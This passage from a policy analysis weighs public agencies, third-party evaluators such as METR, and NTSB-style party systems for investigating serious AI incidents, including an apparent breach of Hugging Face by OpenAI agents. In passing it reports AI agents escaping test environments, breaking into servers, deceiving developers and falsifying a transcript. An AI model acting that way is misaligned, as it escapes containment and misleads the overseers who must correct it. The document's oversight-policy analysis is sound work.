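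This protection would make no sense for a compliance assessment, since the government orders one to find out whether a developer has broken its promises. Investigators should tell staff at the start of each interview which kind of inquiry they are conducting. If the office later wants a compliance assessment of the same events, it should send a different team without access to the protected interviews.

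## Whether a public agency should investigate instead

A roster needs a public office to issue call-outs, settle disputes over evidence and recheck the investigators' work. Since a government would have to build this office anyway, it could also employ the investigators itself, as the United States does for air crashes.

### The case for a public investigator

In The Guardian on 8 September 2026, Mackenzie Arnold and Stephan Llerena of the Institute for Law & AI, a legal research organisation, called for a federal investigator. Common Dreams' *'Urgency Is Real'* (2026) quotes their article at length. They argue that no government agency has both the mandate and the expertise to investigate the Hugging Face breach, and that as far as they know, the only people who examined it did so with OpenAI's consent. They want a body that can compel documents and testimony, has the staff and money to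 examine the AI systems involved, and can bring in outside experts such as METR. It would also tell the public what happened, as air-crash investigators do.

The proposal would also limit the body's power. It could open a case only when an incident met a clearly defined trigger, and it could investigate only that incident. The law would protect some confidential information. One agency would have priority so that a developer did not face several federal inquiries at once.

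Under existing state laws, officials would learn very little about a case like this. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) notes that California, New York and Illinois define a reportable "critical safety incident" in the same way. Three of the definition's four categories require actual harm. The fourth covers a model deceiving its developer, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk. The Hugging Face breach may not meet that definition. If it did, OpenAI would still have had to report little more than the date and a brief summary. Officials would not have learned how hard the test environment was to escape, or whether OpenAI had seen similar incidents before.

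A public investigator could have demanded the records behind OpenAI's published account, which the outside team had no remit to check. It could also have gone to court for the broader data that OpenAI preferred not to supply. Legal powers would have helped less with the missing times of the agents' actions.

This is a convincing argument for public powers, but it leaves open who should read the transcripts. A law could let officials compel disclosure of the evidence and give it to METR. Arnold and Llerena themselves think third-party auditors would be well placed to gather the facts after such an incident. MacKenzie reports in *AI Policy Leaders Urge Trump Administration to Investigate OpenAI Security Incident* that a coalition led by Brad Carson of ARI and Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI also asked the administration for an investigation supported by independent auditors.

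### Leicht's case for third parties

Leicht would send evaluators instead of officials, and his first reason is that the government lacks expertise. The shortage is real, but the government does have some experts at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department body formerly called the AI Safety Institute. CAISI has voluntary testing agreements with Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to Tech Policy Press' *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models*. It focuses largely on national security risks, and industry sources have described it as "sidelined". Leicht calls its staff talented and blames the politics of the department around them. A president who wanted to use CAISI could give it political support much faster than he could train new experts.

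The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, has more than 100 technical staff, so a government can build expertise if it is willing to pay for it. Most US federal salaries are capped at about $200,000, less than half of METR's top advertised pay. Congress could allow higher pay, and one bill from November 2026, the BRIDGE AI Act, would set up a pilot programme to recruit AI specialists to the government's cybersecurity agency. But a public investigator would recruit from the same small pool as METR and Apollo Research. If it hired ten of their researchers, the country would lose a good part of its roster.

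Leicht's argument about rivalry between departments is stronger. The FRONTIER Act would put AI oversight in the Commerce Department, while the ROOT CAUSE Act, another bill from November, would create an investigations board inside the Department of Homeland Security. METR could work for whichever department was given the job. But Congress dealt with a similar problem in 1974, when it passed a law making the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) fully independent of the Transportation Department. An independent AI investigator would be less affected when AI policy moved from one department to another.

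He also expects developers' staff to talk more freely to evaluators they know. He predicts that a company's internal chat channel would go quiet if officials joined it. OpenAI's researchers were open with METR and Redwood in August, although METR's wish to stay on good terms with developers also influenced its report. Nobody has tested how those researchers would treat a public investigator, but in aviation, manufacturers' engineers have worked under government investigators for decades. Leicht's argument is a good reason to put evaluators on the investigation team, whoever leads it.

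Finally, Leicht wants to keep officials out of the daily life of private companies, and he compares such involvement to the Chinese Communist Party's presence in Chinese industry. The comparison is somewhat persuasive for people stationed in a developer's offices all year, but much less so for an investigator who arrives after a serious incident and leaves when the report is done. His own plan also starts with a White House official phoning a company, and no statute would limit what the official can ask for. He concedes that this replaces one objectionable concentration of power with another. A public investigator might intrude less if the law set when it could step in and what it could examine.

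Leicht accepts that the government will have to oversee the evaluators and will need some expertise of its own to do it. He is probably right that this is easier than overseeing the training of frontier models, but the FAA's experience with the Boeing 737 MAX suggests it is still hard. His plan therefore still needs government experts, though fewer than a full public agency would.

### How the National Transportation Safety Board works

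The NTSB investigates every civil aviation accident in the United States, along with significant accidents on railways, roads, waterways and pipelines. According to the NTSB's *The Party System*, it has about 400 employees and takes on roughly 2,500 cases a year. That is about six cases per employee, though many involve small aircraft and need little work. For large cases, the NTSB borrows experts from the companies involved.

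After a major crash, an investigator-in-charge takes a team to the site and invites organisations whose staff, products or activities were involved to become "parties". These usually include the manufacturer and the airline. A major case can involve more than 100 specialists from up to a dozen parties, according to the NTSB's *Aviation Investigation Manual*. Only the FAA has a right to take part. The NTSB can remove any other party that withholds information or disrupts the work.

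The NTSB's *Certification of Party Representative*, which each party's representatives must sign, comes with a guide to how investigations proceed. Specialists join groups that each document one aspect of the accident under an NTSB investigator. They sign a shared set of notes before they leave, and any member who disagrees writes the objection on them. Lawyers and insurers cannot take part. Members cannot pass information to colleagues outside the investigation without permission, even if the company wants to start preparing its defence.

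The parties' role in the investigation ends when the analysis begins. NTSB staff work out the cause, although each party can submit proposed findings for the public file. The Board members then discuss the final report at a public meeting where the parties cannot speak to them.

A manufacturer that helps establish the facts of a crash may also face lawsuits over it. RAND's *Safety in the Skies*, a study from around 2000, found that the party system works well in most circumstances despite these conflicts of interest, perhaps partly because the parties have different interests. If a manufacturer's engineers play down a design fault, the airline's specialists have a good reason to point it out. RAND was more worried about the NTSB's own shortage of training, equipment and facilities, which threatened its ability to lead.

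#### Courts, crimes and recommendations

A statute reproduced by govinfo, the government's official publishing site, bars the use of any part of a Board report as evidence in a lawsuit for damages over the accident. In *Olympic Air v. Helicopter Technology*, a federal court struck out an NTSB report and the parts of an expert's statement that relied on it, according to Mondaq's *Federal Court Strikes NTSB Report And Expert Opinion That Relied On It*. But the underlying facts remain available to both sides, and the investigators' factual reports are generally admissible. Parties to the investigation also promise not to claim legal privilege over what they learn through it.

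The ban covers only civil suits for damages. If Congress copied the wording for AI, a state attorney general trying to fine a developer might still be able to use the report.

A public agency investigating AI incidents would need a different rule on crime from the one used in aviation. The NTSB's *The Investigative Process* explains that when an accident turns out to be a criminal act, the police or the FBI take the lead. Few plane crashes are crimes, but an AI agent that breaks into another company's servers does something that would usually be a crime if a person did it. Hugging Face reported the July breach to law enforcement. A law that copied the aviation rule could put detectives in charge of many of the most important AI cases, and they would be looking for a guilty person rather than a flaw in training. The agency should be able to continue its safety investigation alongside the criminal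 one.

The NTSB has subpoena power, but it can only recommend changes. In February 2026, the NTSB (2026) complained to lawmakers that a bill written after the deadly mid-air collision near Washington's Reagan National Airport would leave out many of the agency's recommendations, including one to require a collision-warning technology called ADS-B In. An AI investigator without regulatory powers would also depend on Congress and regulators to act on its recommendations.

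### What an AI roster could copy

The most useful thing to copy is the treatment of the company under investigation. As a party, OpenAI would have supplied engineers to explain its systems under someone else's direction, but would not have chosen the evidence or taken part in the analysis. Hugging Face could also have been a party, since it had its own server records and little reason to make OpenAI look good.

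The rule on internal reviews would also help. The federal regulation published by FindLaw requires a party that reviews its own procedures because of an accident to tell the investigator-in-charge and hand over the findings. The party must mark any legally privileged passages, and the NTSB decides whether making them public is necessary. An AI developer that ran a private inquiry for its lawyers would probably resist this obligation, so a roster law should include it from the start.

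The NTSB can also open a case because a problem keeps recurring, even when no single accident is catastrophic. The statute, also on govinfo, lists this as a separate ground. By late August 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the UK's AI Security Institute had all disclosed serious failures to contain AI agents, according to LawAI (2026), the Institute for Law & AI's own news page. An AI investigator with the same power could have looked at all four together. (The British case also shows that a government laboratory may need outside investigators too.)

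However, listed organisations would not be parties. The NTSB almost never lets parties use outside consultants in its investigative groups, because it wants people who know the product first-hand. METR would instead do the work of the NTSB's own investigators, who lead the groups and analyse the results. The NTSB borrows experts mainly to establish facts, so aviation offers little evidence on whether a public agency can borrow its leading experts.

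The threat of removal from the investigation would also work less well on a frontier developer than on an airline. An airline wants to stay involved, partly to learn quickly what it needs to fix. A frontier developer may be the only company that understands its model, so removing it could hurt the investigators more than the developer. The investigators would also need fines or a court order.

A public agency may also work too slowly. The NTSB usually takes one to two years to finish a major investigation. It can issue urgent recommendations earlier, and an AI investigator would need to do so routinely.

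### The Cyber Safety Review Board

The United States has already tried a public review board for major hacks. President Biden ordered it in May 2021, and the Department of Homeland Security set it up in February 2022. Its first 15 members, who served part-time, were private-sector experts and senior officials from agencies such as the FBI and the National Security Agency. The chair was Robert Silvers, a Homeland Security official, and his deputy was Heather Adkins, a security executive at Google.

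The board could not compel anyone to give it evidence. Its first report, in July 2022, covered a flaw in Log4j, free software used all over the internet. Its second, in August 2023, covered Lapsus$, a loose group of hackers that included teenagers and broke into large companies with fairly simple methods.

In its third report, in April 2024, the board was much tougher on a single company. Chinese hackers had forged credentials for Microsoft's email service in 2023 and read the messages of senior US officials. The board concluded that the intrusion was preventable and that Microsoft's security culture was inadequate. It also found that Microsoft had published a likely explanation for how the hackers got the key they used for the forgery, later realised there was no evidence for that explanation, and left it uncorrected for months. Microsoft corrected the statement in March 2024, after the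 board had repeatedly asked about it.

The board got this result without a subpoena because Microsoft cooperated. Microsoft sells a lot of software to the government, and a company with less to lose might have refused. Adkins, who worked at Google, did not serve as deputy chair for the review because Google competes with Microsoft. Part-time members with industry jobs bring expertise at low cost, but conflicts of interest can exclude them from the cases where the board needs them.

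The board was also politically weak. Biden had ordered it to begin with the SolarWinds hack, in which Russian spies got into several federal agencies, but it never reviewed that case. In January 2025 the new Trump administration dismissed the members of Homeland Security's advisory committees, including this board. The board was then reviewing Salt Typhoon, a Chinese operation against American telephone companies, and never published a report on it. Because the board existed under an executive order, the administration could stop its work without Congress's approval.

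### The ROOT CAUSE Act

On 18 November 2026, the Republican Morgan Luttrell and the Democrat Ritchie Torres introduced the ROOT CAUSE Act, which would establish a similar board by law. The National Cyber and AI Investigations Board would sit inside the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of Homeland Security. It would examine significant cyber incidents affecting US organisations, identify their root causes and recommend ways to prevent further incidents. In September, opponents had blocked a bill to create an AI Safety Board.

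The new board would have no regulatory or enforcement power, and its reviews would not assign civil or criminal liability. Infosecurity Magazine lists planned rules on membership, conflicts of interest, access to information and protection of sensitive material, but does not mention subpoenas. If the final law did not grant subpoena power, the board would be in much the same position as its predecessor when a company refused to cooperate.

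It also covers less than its name suggests. The Hugging Face breach would qualify because it was a cyber attack on a US company, but a case where a model helped someone design a biological weapon, or hid its behaviour from its developer without breaking into anything, might not.

A majority of members would have to vote to open each review. This could keep the board from reviewing minor cases, but it could also let members block an embarrassing one. A law could require a review after certain named incidents and keep the vote for all others. A statute would make the board harder to abolish than its predecessor, although an administration could still leave its seats empty. Like the FRONTIER Act, the bill will have to be reintroduced if it doesn't pass before this Congress ends in January.

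### Which tasks suit public staff

*Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) compares nine auditing systems from other industries to work out who should audit advanced AI. It recommends that public bodies take part directly in the most safety-critical tests, especially those that need access to a model's internal workings, because the risks are large, the information is sensitive, and verifying developers' claims is expensive. Private auditors under public oversight could more efficiently handle security, company governance and tests that use a model only from the outside.

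In 2026 almost the opposite happened in the United States, where non-profits such as METR did much of the most sensitive work inside developers because they had the skills and the developers let them in. Stein and colleagues may still be right about where the work should end up, but they think a large jurisdiction might need hundreds of public employees for auditing. The US government could not hire that many suitable people before the next serious incident.

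The study concerns audits, and the work of an incident investigation divides differently. Some tasks require public authority and others require rare technical skill, but few require both.

| Task | Who should do it | Why |
|---|---|---|
| **Opening a case and writing the questions** | Agency | Voters can hold officials responsible for using state power |
| **Compelling evidence** | Agency | A private body should not be able to issue a subpoena |
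| **Reading transcripts and rerunning the model** | Listed organisation | Few people can do it, and most of them work outside government |
| **Examining weapons-related material** | Agency staff with security clearances, plus a cleared specialist if needed | A leak could be extremely dangerous |
| **Interviewing the developer's staff** | Both | Engineers may talk more freely to evaluators, while officials can explain their legal protection |
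| **Deciding what happened and why** | Listed organisation | Officials cannot soften an awkward finding |
| **Ordering or recommending repairs** | Agency | Someone has to weigh safety against cost on the public's behalf |

### A combined model

In the imaginary storage break-in, the agency would open the case and appoint one of its own staff as investigator-in-charge. It would call in three people from each of two listed organisations. The developer and the storage company would become parties and supply engineers. If the developer withheld its training records, the investigator-in-charge would issue a subpoena while the team kept working on the login records. The parties would check the factual notes and then leave. The listed organisations would write the findings, and the agency would publish them with its own recommendations.

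Such an agency could be small. The figures below are a rough guess, based on three cases at a time.

| Work | Public staff | Of whom AI specialists |
|---|---|---|
| **Round-the-clock desk for incident reports** | 5 | 0 |
| **Case teams** (a lead investigator, a technical deputy and a lawyer for each of three cases) | 9 | 3 |
| **Rechecking the listed organisations' work** | 6 | 5 |
| **Secure computers and evidence storage** | 5 | 1 |
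| **Total** | 25 | 9 |

At $300,000 a person, including overheads, this would cost $7.5 million a year on top of the roster. The government would need to find nine AI specialists, which would be hard because they are scarce, but much more realistic than finding hundreds. Experienced accident investigators and lawyers could do most of the other jobs.

#### Weak points

The investigator-in-charge might not understand the work well enough to direct it. Someone from the NTSB would know how to preserve evidence and run a team, but might accept a bad explanation of why an agent falsified its transcript. The technical deputy is there to prevent this, so if three deputies left for better-paid jobs, the agency would be in a position like the FAA's when it certified the 737 MAX.

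Sharing the work also makes it easier for each side to avoid blame. If a report missed the cause of an incident, the listed organisation could say the agency had asked the wrong questions, and the agency could say it had relied on the experts. Both should record each important decision and who made it. The listed organisation should also be able to publish any request for evidence that the agency refused to enforce.

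Engineers may also be less candid if they ask for a lawyer when a federal official joins the interview. The agency could let evaluators conduct the first interviews alone and bring in an official only when someone refuses to answer, but staff would still know that the agency had sent the evaluators.

An agency that both regulated developers and investigated incidents might be lenient about its own mistakes. If it had approved a safety framework that later failed, its investigators would have to criticise their colleagues. The NTSB can criticise the FAA because it is a separate body. This is a reason to keep the AI investigator out of the Commerce office that the FRONTIER Act would create, even though two offices would compete for the same few specialists.

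Political control is the hardest weakness to fix. A law could list the incidents that require an investigation, give the agency's leaders fixed terms and prevent officials from editing the findings, but these measures would not guarantee independence. In May 2025, President Trump removed the NTSB's vice-chair, Alvin Brown, before Brown's term had ended. An administration could also underfund an AI agency or decline to enforce its subpoenas. If that happened, the listed organisations could keep investigating, but only with the developers' permission.
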